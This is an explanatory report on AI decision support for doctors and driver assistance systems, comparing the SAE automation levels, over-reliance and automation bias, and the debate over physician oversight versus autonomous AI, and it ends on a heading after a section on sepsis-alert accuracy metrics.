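# AI Decision Support for Doctors and Drivers: Assisting or Replacing Human Judgement

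## What diagnostic support and driver assistance systems do

Diagnostic support systems are programs that help doctors detect and identify disease. Driver assistance systems are the sensors and software in a car that warn the driver, brake or steer. Different industries build them and different regulators oversee them, but they put people in much the same position. A radiologist reading scans with software that marks possible signs of disease and a motorist using automatic steering on a motorway both work with a machine that is usually right, but they have to notice when it is wrong and remain answerable for what happens.

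Most of the medical tools, and the simpler car systems, are decision support, which is software that gives a person information, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Other car systems act by themselves, whether for a second or an hour.

### Tools in the clinic

The most familiar medical tools are computer-aided detection programs, which highlight parts of a scan that may show something abnormal, such as a polyp in the colon or a nodule in the lung. The doctor decides whether the mark means anything. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software as a medical device. Its guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) distinguishes it from diagnostic software, which also assesses the finding. For example, a diagnostic program might mark lung nodules and estimate the probability that each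 is malignant, which gives the doctor most of an opinion as well as a place to look.

Triage software analyses scans before a radiologist has opened them and alerts specialists to the ones that look urgent, so that those can be read sooner. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a radiologist's guide from 2026, gives bleeding inside the skull and clots in the arteries of the lung as examples. Under the US regulation that FindLaw (2025) reproduces, triage software does not mark a spot on the image or remove any case from the reading queue. A radiologist therefore still reads any urgent scan that the software misses, in its usual turn.

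A third group of programs works from the patient's record. They combine measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results into a risk score, and alert staff when a patient on the ward seems to be getting worse. They are often used to warn of sepsis, an extreme and sometimes deadly reaction to infection. Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) cites a systematic review in which machine-learning models predicted sepsis earlier than traditional methods, though their performance depended on the quality of their data. Staff still have to go to the bedside, order tests and decide on antibiotics after an alert.

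Newer tools use large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, to suggest diagnoses. The doctor types in the history and findings, gets back a list of possible explanations, and can question it. One such tool is OpenEvidence, a chatbot for physicians. According to a New York Times article quoted in Currier's *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026), doctors use it to ask specific medical questions or to "bounce ideas off it".

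An LLM can also check the notes and prescriptions a doctor has already written for a visit and flag possible errors, such as a drug that clashes with a recorded allergy. The doctor has then formed a view before seeing the software's output. This order may matter, because a diagnosis the software suggests first can influence the doctor's later judgements.

### Tools in the car

The simplest driver assistance systems only give warnings. Forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car is about to hit something ahead. Lane departure warning beeps or shakes the wheel when the car drifts over a line without a turn signal, and blind spot detection lights a symbol by the mirror when another vehicle is alongside. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes how several of these systems have been extended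 so that the car also acts. Lane departure prevention nudges the car back with light braking or steering. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not respond to an imminent collision.

Driver assistance software needs more certainty to brake than to warn the driver, because an unnecessary emergency stop on a highway can cause a crash, while an unnecessary chime is a nuisance. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars that struck stationary vehicles at night in 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. On that model, radar alone can trigger a warning about a moving object, but emergency braking needs high confidence from radar and camera together. In Philadelphia, the software requested a warning no more than 0.2 seconds before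 impact, too late to help, and never requested braking.

Other systems run continuously. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Ford's BlueCruise, the system in use in both crashes, combines the two and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Its driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking. The car issues an alert if the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds.

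### The SAE levels and what the driver still owes

Engineers and regulators classify these continuous systems using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by how the driving is divided between the driver and the system.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
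|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or brakes or steers for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed continuously | Drives, and does everything else |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed continuously | Drives: watches the road, responds to hazards, takes over |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Stands ready to take over on request or after a failure |
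| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving within limited areas or conditions | Rides |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides |

People commonly use "driver assistance" to mean everything from a warning chime up to Level 2, which is broader than SAE's use of the phrase. SAE's levels describe the feature that is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the highway and at Level 0 ten minutes later in town.

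The most important distinction for the driver is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the human is still driving, even if the car steers, accelerates and brakes for an hour without help. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a leaflet for the public, says you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". According to the NTSB, Level 2 drivers must constantly supervise the surroundings, detect and respond to hazards, and take over whenever the automation fails. Unlike Level 3 drivers, they cannot wait for the car to prompt them to take over, because a Level 2 system can fail without detecting that it has failed.

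That duty can be hard to meet because drivers cannot always tell what a system's limits are. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control on these cars so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had never registered as moving. The company wanted to avoid false alarms from signs and overpasses. The owner's manual warned about the system's limitations in general terms but did not mention this one, so a driver at 70 mph was responsible for responding to a stopped car without specific notice that the cruise control would not slow for it. Drivers also keep the duty when they are inattentive. SAE International says that a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on "still has the role of driver", even while neglecting it.

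### Informing, intervening and operating

SAE International excludes warnings and emergency braking from its definition of driving automation, and its reasons provide a distinction that also applies to medicine. A system may inform a person, as a collision warning does. It may intervene briefly when the person has failed to act, as emergency braking does. Or it may operate, doing the task continuously while the person watches, as Level 2 systems do.

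These systems differ in the work they leave to the driver. Drivers with a warning system or emergency braking drive as they would without it and respond to any alert. Drivers with a system that operates the car have a new job, supervising it, in which they may do nothing for long stretches and then have a few seconds to respond correctly. Whether people can supervise well is a separate question from how well the system steers.

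One car often has all three. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a study by a partnership of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, covers 98 million vehicles, and every one with emergency braking also had forward collision warning. Many cars also have lane centring and adaptive cruise control.

Most decision support in medicine informs doctors and leaves them to act. It includes marks on scans, triage alerts, risk scores, suggested diagnoses and checks on notes. Intervention is rarer, though prescribing software that blocks a dangerous dose until the doctor changes the order would count. The FDA guidance also describes a program that would go well beyond informing by identifying normal MRI scans, which no clinician would then need to review. Because nobody would supervise the software on those scans, it is closer to a Level 4 taxi than to a Level 2 car.

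These categories describe how a tool is meant to work, but actual use can differ. If a doctor signs off a chatbot's diagnosis without thinking it through, the chatbot's output is in effect the decision, even though its formal role is to inform the doctor.

### Words for error and for misplaced trust

Several terms describe the machine's own performance. Sensitivity is the share of real cases or hazards that a test or alarm catches. Software that flags 90 of the 100 cancers in a set of mammograms has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. If the same software flags 50 of 1,000 healthy women, its specificity is 95%. Each of those 50 flags is a false alarm, which is an alert or action when nothing is wrong. A car braking hard for an overpass is another example. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right. When a disease is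 rare, this value can be low even for a test with high sensitivity and specificity.

Over-reliance means depending on a machine more than its performance justifies. The NTSB found it in the San Antonio crash. The driver was distracted, probably by the navigation display, when the car hit a stationary vehicle at about 74 mph, killing the other driver.

Over-reliance takes two overlapping forms. Automation complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works. For example, a doctor might compare every AI-written summary with the chart for the first month, find no mistakes, and stop comparing. Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour because the software did not mark it. Complacency in monitoring often leads to bias in decisions, but a doctor can also study a wrong suggestion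 carefully and still accept it.

Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting or ignoring correct machine advice. A nurse who dismisses a correct sepsis alert because the last ten were false has under-relied, though understandably. Drivers can reject a whole system by switching it off. Mueller cites observations of more than 2,000 vehicles that arrived at dealerships in 2023. Emergency braking was on in 93% of them, but the lane warning was on in just 57% of those whose lane system could only warn.

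Deskilling is a slower effect in which people who rely on a machine for a task lose the ability to do it unaided, like a driver who can no longer park without the camera.

### How common the systems are

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ASTP, the federal office for health information technology. Of the hospitals that used it, 92% did so to predict the course of inpatients' health or their risks. Hospitals belonging to a larger system were much more likely to have predictive AI (86%) than independent ones (37%). Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures measure whether the software is installed, not whether staff act on it.

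Figures for individual doctors are harder to interpret. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reported that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. In the underlying survey, the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% used at least one application, and the other 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered. Much of that use is paperwork and reading. Only 17% used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. Yet the article that Currier quotes says more than half of US physicians regularly use OpenEvidence, which by the company's own count handled 30 million questions and consultations in one month. These findings may be compatible if many doctors who ask a chatbot about a hard case think of it as looking something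 up rather than diagnosis.

Counts of approved devices do not settle the matter, because they mostly cover a different technology. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counted about 1,450 FDA-authorised AI devices in June 2026, apparently none of them built on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorted the 1,357 entries on the FDA's list in January by function. Of these, 57.5% were for interpreting images or signals, and another 28% were for alerts, risk scores and triage. Radiology had 76.5% of all entries. Merging repeated products leaves 1,063 entries.

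Nearly all new cars have the basic tools. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) tracked 14 features and found 10 of them on more than half of model year 2023 vehicles. MITRE, the non-profit that runs PARTS, reported that five features had passed 90%, including forward collision warning and emergency braking. Adaptive cruise control and lane centring, which together make up Level 2, were each on more than half. According to Mueller, the 20 carmakers in a voluntary agreement have since fitted emergency braking to at least 95% of their new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds.

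Higher levels of automation remain scarce. Mercedes-Benz first offered Level 3 to American buyers in the 2024 model year, Level 4 exists only in services such as robotaxis and freight, and Level 5 does not exist. Cars already on the road also lag well behind new models. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, appeared on some 1995 models but became standard on all new cars only in 2017, and Mueller does not expect it to reach 95% of vehicles in use before the 2030s.

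## Three views on how people and machines should share the work

Doctors, engineers and investors who find these systems useful disagree about how to divide the work. One camp wants the person to decide with the machine's help. A second wants the machine to act alone on any task it does better than people. A third wants role separation, where the person and the machine handle different tasks or cases instead of both judging the same one. The camps overlap, since several of the people below favour different arrangements for different tasks.

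### The person decides with the machine's help

The main American medical associations hold the first view. The American Medical Association (AMA) uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", to stress that the software assists. Its staff writers also use the phrase, as Lubell (2025) does in *AMA CEO*. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, says in a position statement that it wants AI to "complement and not supplant" physicians' reasoning (quoted in Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026).

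Working doctors seem to agree. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a survey by Sermo, a social network for physicians, in which 99% said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. Doctors have an obvious interest in that answer. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and broadly shares their view, acknowledged this in an interview for KFF's *AI* (2026). He said that if clinicians feared for their jobs, they would present some of their resistance as concern for patient safety.

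The case begins with the idea that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. Wachter describes asking a chatbot for the possible causes of a patient's illness. He might find the first two suggestions clever and new to him, and dismiss the third as crazy. This only works for someone who knows enough medicine to tell good suggestions from bad ones, so he wants medical schools to keep teaching diagnosis even though software can now do much of it.

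Doctors may also know things about the patient that the software does not. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue this in a commentary, which UVA Research News summarises in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases. But they write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", because real patients often have several diseases at once, live in circumstances that the trials behind a guideline did not cover, or want something other than what the trials measured.

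Some of that context is information a patient could type into a chat window. The argument is stronger when the decision depends on a choice between values. Wachter gives the example of two cancer treatments, one costing $20,000 and the other $200,000. The expensive one adds six months to life expectancy and cures one patient in 100. More accurate diagnosis would not settle which to recommend. If software makes the recommendation, somebody at a hospital, an insurer or a software company has already decided how to weigh the extra cost against the benefit.

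Parsons and Rodman emphasize accountability most. A doctor who will answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". But they say this ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision". That condition is hard to meet, since a doctor who signs off forty AI-drafted treatment plans in a morning is formally accountable for them but has probably not reasoned about most of them. The arrangement may also be unfair to the doctor. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter says that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, asks whether it is right to make the physician the safeguard against an AI that was correct the last 20 times, when the physician is the one the patient will sue.

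The AMA is preparing for the possibility that its view will not prevail. According to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), a June 2026 resolution called for auditable data on safety and efficacy. It also directed the AMA to study how governments might license autonomous and semiautonomous AI that performs clinical work. One supporter, Avani Patel, wanted the AMA to affirm that medicine "must remain under physician oversight".

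Wachter's book *A Giant Leap* (2026) takes a more flexible position than the associations do. He expects the best care to come from physicians who use AI, and calls care by AI alone medicine's "economy class". But he compares AI with the care people actually get, in a city where finding a primary care doctor is nearly impossible. "AI doesn't have to be perfect to be better," he writes, in a line quoted in Publishers Weekly's review. He has no patience with colleagues who call the doctor-patient relationship sacred, because he thinks they end the discussion before anyone has looked at data. He would decide task by task, and he welcomes a trial in Utah that lets an AI company refill certain low-risk prescriptions without a physician's review.

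Wachter's reason for moving slowly elsewhere is partly political. In KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), he predicts that AI will sooner or later cause a patient's death, and that a death before the public trusts the technology could set it back five years. He therefore wants hospitals to start with drafting notes and summarising charts, where mistakes are rarely fatal, and work up to diagnosis and treatment.

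Carmakers defend supervised driving on similar grounds. In a 2016 essay, *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that partial automation, when used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or legal liability. The car monitors every direction continuously, without fatigue, and the driver deals with whatever it cannot handle. Supervision also lets a company sell the system, and collect driving data to improve it, before it can cope with every road. Musk expected regulators around the world to require about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved unsupervised cars.

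Much depends on the condition "when people used it correctly". A doctor who doubts the software can usually take a minute to think or order another test, but a driver heading for a stopped lorry may have only two seconds to react and must already be watching the road.

### The machine acts alone once it is better

The best-known statement of the second view, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow, the investor Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal. The Khoslas stand to gain if the argument is right. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. Vinod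 Khosla has also invested in Curai. His present stake is not only in autonomy, however, as he discloses in Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* that he has invested in a start-up, co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants.

Emanuel and his co-authors argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five kinds of thinking: eliciting information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because the software is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill. Their main argument is that once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, a doctor who reviews its work makes the result worse. They base this on comparisons of people, machines and the two working together, including a meta-analysis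 of 106 experiments. They forecast that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

Emanuel explained to Southwick how a doctor's second opinion could do harm, using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the AI would make one mistake and give 999 correct answers. A reviewing doctor who finds the mistake but wrongly overrules even 1% of the correct answers removes one error and adds about ten.

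The same reasoning works for any level of accuracy. Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. Review improves accuracy only if (1 − *p*) × *c* is greater than *p* × *s*. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor who corrects every error improves accuracy only by spoiling fewer than one in nine right answers. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, the limit is about one in a thousand.

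This is a good argument, but it does not show that review must fail. A doctor who overrules the software only in the few cases it clearly cannot handle could keep *s* close to zero and still help. The sum also counts every error equally. Preventing one death may well be worth several unnecessary blood tests, so a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy could still leave patients safer.

Emanuel and his co-authors doubt that doctors can be so selective. They point to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override a program's advice even after hearing that the program is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. They also cite chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for years afterwards a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but by 2017 that was no longer true. Chess is a favourable example for them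 because both players can see the whole board and everyone agrees on who has won.

The authors exclude radiology from their claim because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They also leave surgery, childbirth and other physical work to people for now, and acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need skilled doctors for power cuts and cyberattacks, but it is unclear where those doctors would get their practice.

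Critics focused on the simulated cases. Eric Topol, a cardiologist and researcher at Scripps Research, wrote on X that the superiority of AI "remains unproven". Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, draws on decades of efforts to improve hospitals in his reply, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. In those efforts, staff often did better on the chosen measures without patients doing any better. Picking the right test and following a guideline are steps towards good care, so he wants comparisons that follow real patients through to their outcomes. Emanuel agrees that such studies are scarce. He attributes this to a lack of rules covering regulation, liability and payment, without which hospitals can hardly run them.

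The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected to the idea of medicine as a set of tasks. He told Axios that carrying out a diagnostic test is not by itself practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Most people would probably say no today, but their answer would reflect how much they trust LLMs and wouldn't test Emanuel's claim about accuracy.

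Wachter replied that AI will often outperform doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts, and that doctors may hinder it. But he objected that real patients do not supply curated facts, because they do not know which of their symptoms matter. He added that doctors may also do useful work that goes unnoticed until they are replaced, just as a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door learns too late that he also kept an eye on strangers, found taxis and recognised guests.

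Wachter published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply in his own newsletter as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They argued that a patient who talks to the AI directly can correct it, and that the AI can ask follow-up questions, as a doctor would. They added that keeping a doorman causes no deaths, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. They compared physician oversight to letting people keep driving cars with automatic safety features when driverless cars would kill fewer people. Wachter now expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases, but he still thinks his opponents undervalue the other things physicians bring, and that patients will still want them.

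Some of those things may not need a physician. Prasad, an oncologist who finds the JAMA argument plausible, asks how much of an oncologist's week is really spent on end-of-life conversations. A nurse or a palliative care doctor could offer the same comfort. Patients would still have human contact, but there would be much less reason to have a specialist check the AI.

The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for giving a platform to people with money at stake. That complaint is a good reason to check their argument closely, but it doesn't refute the argument. The doctors who want to keep final authority also have their livelihoods at stake.

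Driverless-car developers reached the second view by a different route. In its monthly report for October 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, described lending cars to Google employees in the autumn of 2012. The employees had volunteered to use them for the freeway part of their commutes. They promised in writing to pay attention the whole time, and they knew that a camera was filming them. They loved the experience, and some arrived home with energy to spare, but the recordings showed one man turning round to look for a phone charger on the back seat while the car was doing 65 mph. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that test users had also napped and put on make-up.

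Google's engineers concluded that people trust a machine very quickly once they have seen it work, and then struggle to switch in and out of driving. A driver who takes over may not know what is happening around the car. The team considered features to keep drivers engaged, but chose to build a car that would never need to hand back control. They also wanted a car that people who cannot drive could use.

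Waymo's reasons differ from those in JAMA. Emanuel and his co-authors fear under-reliance, where people interfere with a machine that is right. Google's engineers saw over-reliance, in people who would not have stepped in if the machine had been wrong. As long as a person stays involved, the remedies conflict, because a doctor who learns to defer more will also accept more of the machine's mistakes. Removing the person solves both problems but leaves nobody to catch the machine's errors, so it makes sense only when those errors do less harm than the errors the person and machine make together.

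Wachter draws the opposite lesson from Waymo. He notes that engineers began with cruise control and automatic braking, then drove millions of miles with someone watching, and only then removed the driver. He wants medicine to follow the same path. However, Waymo employed people to watch its test drives and decided against asking customers to do this on their way to work. A hospital that copied Waymo closely would pay trained staff to check the AI during a trial period rather than add this to a busy doctor's duties.

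If no person makes the decision, someone else has to be responsible for mistakes. One proposal is to give the company the legal role of a doctor. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Under the bill, a state would license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI, and a patient who relied on the service would have a provider-patient relationship with it. The state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 and did not pass them.

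### Separate roles for person and machine

Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and Topol proposed a third arrangement in the journal Radiology in July 2025. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a release from the journal's publisher, sets out their case. They think current evidence favours neither close collaboration on every scan nor complete automation. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said. Some ignore good advice and others follow bad advice, and it is hard to train people out of one habit without pushing them into the other. Rajpurkar and Topol would therefore settle in advance who does what, so radiologists don't have to decide again for each image.

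One proposal describes three ways for radiologists and AI to share the work. In the AI-first model, software starts the job, for example by pulling the relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the software then writes the report and recommends follow-up. In the case allocation model, the practice sorts cases by how complex and how clear they are. AI handles some of them entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest.

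A hospital could use more than one of these models. Rajpurkar and Topol imagine a trauma centre that has AI read chest X-rays first overnight, then switches to the doctor-first model when it is teaching residents, who need to form their own opinions. In a screening programme, software might clear the normal scans and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. Rajpurkar expects the real progress to come when practices choose a model for each situation instead of looking for one to use everywhere.

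These models separate the roles to very different degrees. The doctor-first model separates them most clearly, since a later suggestion cannot mislead a radiologist who has already reached a view, but the software gives no help with the diagnosis itself. In the AI-first model, the radiologist makes the final decision, but a summary that omits an old cancer may shape what the radiologist looks for. If the software has also read the X-ray, this model is hard to distinguish from the assistance that Rajpurkar and Topol want to move away from.

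Case allocation goes furthest. It amounts to the second view for the scans that the software clears, because nobody checks them for missed tumours. Ordinary triage software is a much more cautious approach, since it leaves every scan in the radiologist's queue. Allocation also requires knowing in advance which cases the AI is good at. If the software does the sorting and misjudges its own limits, it can assign patients wrongly between itself and the doctor.

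Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test the idea by measuring accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, with the results made public. They also want a body to certify AI systems for clinical work, because judging how a tool fits into a hospital's routine goes beyond what the FDA usually does. They think the turning point will come when one system can handle the same range of tasks as a senior medical resident.

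In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), Topol gives another reason for wanting machines to take over part of the work. He argues that AI could relieve clinicians of data entry and screen time and give them back their time with patients. This is close to what the AMA wants. Wachter's task-by-task approach is similar to case allocation. The Utah programme assigns the machine a defined set of routine refills and sends patients who report a reaction to the medicine to a doctor.

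Toyota developed a version of role separation for cars and called it Guardian. Gill Pratt, who led the Toyota Research Institute, presented it at technology shows from 2017 alongside Chauffeur, a planned self-driving car. With Guardian, the human drives all the time. The car watches the road and the driver, and steps in only when it predicts a crash that the driver won't avoid. It might brake, steer or accelerate, and then it gives control back.

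Toyota later refined the idea by borrowing from fighter jets. The pilot of a modern jet moves the stick to show what the aircraft should do, and a computer adjusts the control surfaces thousands of times a minute while keeping the plane within safe limits. A driver using Guardian would likewise steer freely in ordinary conditions and feel stronger corrections as the car neared its safe limits. In 2019 Pratt showed footage of a three-car crash on a California highway, recorded by a Toyota research car with a person driving. He argued that Guardian could have kept the research car out of the collision by accelerating.

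Guardian reverses the roles in a Level 2 car by having the machine supervise the driver. Software suits this role because it can watch an empty road for hours without getting bored. The driver stays busy and so is more likely to remain alert and in practice. Automatic emergency braking is a limited form of this. The nearest equivalent in medicine is software that checks a doctor's finished notes for errors.

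One drawback of Guardian is that it doesn't relieve drivers of the tedium of a long motorway journey, and that relief is a large part of what buyers of hands-free systems pay for. Like emergency braking, Guardian also needs very high confidence before it overrules the driver. Reaching that confidence in every situation requires much of the same perception and prediction as a driverless car. An engineer who built a perfect Guardian would have done most of the work of building a Chauffeur, and would face Waymo's question of why the human should be driving at all. Pratt's answer was that Guardian could save lives sooner, because it can help in some situations before it can handle all of them.

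### The factual questions that divide them

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much it matters to a sick person that a human is looking after them, but most of it depends on facts that nobody can settle by argument.

The three views differ on whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. The AMA's position depends on their doing better, at least when the person is an expert. Emanuel and his co-authors think the advantage disappears once the machine is far enough ahead of the person. Rajpurkar and Topol suspect that the answer varies from case to case, so they want to sort the cases. Even a clear result on accuracy wouldn't show whether outcomes improve. Patients might live no longer after a better diagnosis, and a car that brakes well in a test might not prevent deaths on real roads.

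Another question is whether people can supervise a machine that is nearly always right. Hands-free driving and having a doctor sign off on an AI's plan both depend entirely on people being able to do this. If they cannot, the first camp could still defend tools that inform the person doing the work, but not tools that do the work while a person watches.

All three views also depend on people keeping their skills, though to different degrees. Wachter's view needs doctors who can recognise a crazy suggestion, and Emanuel's needs doctors who can cope when the computers are down. Under case allocation, a radiologist would see mostly difficult scans, and it is unclear whether anyone can learn to read those without years of reading easy ones.

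The last question, who is responsible for failures, is only partly a legal one. Parsons and Rodman believe that people who must answer for a decision make it more carefully. Mello worries that they may simply take the blame for a decision they had no real chance to correct. Researchers can observe which of these happens in clinics and cars, and whether a company that holds the licence fixes its product after it has hurt someone.

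## How timeliness, accuracy and safety are measured

People on different sides of this dispute often cite different measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Emanuel and his co-authors rely mostly on accuracy, Ranji asks about patients' outcomes, and Google's engineers worried about whether a driver could take over in time.

### Where to set the alarm

Most alarms are based on a score. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals run inside their electronic records, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. The hospital picks a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a score passes it. Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but also flags more patients who don't have it. Because the scores of patients with and without sepsis overlap in practice, no threshold avoids both missed cases and false alarms.

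Researchers often summarise a model with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but a nurse can't work out from it how many alerts to expect or how many will be real.

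*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The model's AUC was a respectable 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the systems, the study set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis.

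Most of those alerts were false because sepsis is uncommon, and the problem gets worse as the danger gets rarer. Suppose danger is present once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In 100,000 checks there are 100 real dangers, of which the alarm catches 99. It also goes off in 1% of the 99,900 harmless checks, which adds 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real. In general,

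positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)],

where the base rate is the share of checks in which the danger is present.

Making this alarm perfectly sensitive would barely help, since only about 9% of its warnings would still be correct. Raising its specificity to 99.9% would lift that share to about 50%. When a danger is rare, designers therefore have a strong reason to require more evidence before the alarm goes off, as Ford did with automatic braking, but the system then misses more real hazards.

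An alarm that is right 9% of the time may still be useful. It produces about ten false alarms for each real one, so responding to it is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one real danger outweighs the burden of ten unnecessary responses. It easily does when the driver only has to glance at the road.

### Counting by patient or by alert

The same model can look good or bad depending on whether it is evaluated per patient or per prediction. A patient who stays for several days may receive hundreds of scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second Epic model both ways on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area.

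Researchers testing a sepsis prediction score first counted each hospitalisation once. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then checked hourly throughout each stay whether the highest score of the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

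The hourly figures are closer to what staff experience. Counting by patient means choosing which eight hours to count by knowing when sepsis began, which nobody on the ward knows. It also leaves out false alerts that a patient set off days before becoming septic. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, so they had little time to set off false alerts.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version of the model, but a hospital can improve it by tuning it to its own patients. All the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had done this. Counting every prediction, they found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis within 12 hours. Staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in that time.

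The same threshold can also be more or less accurate depending on a patient's age. In the Boston data, a threshold of 25 caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without it. In patients over 69, it caught 67% of cases but also flagged almost a third of those without sepsis. A ward of elderly patients would therefore have a much higher false alarm rate than the hospital average.

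### What false alarms do to people

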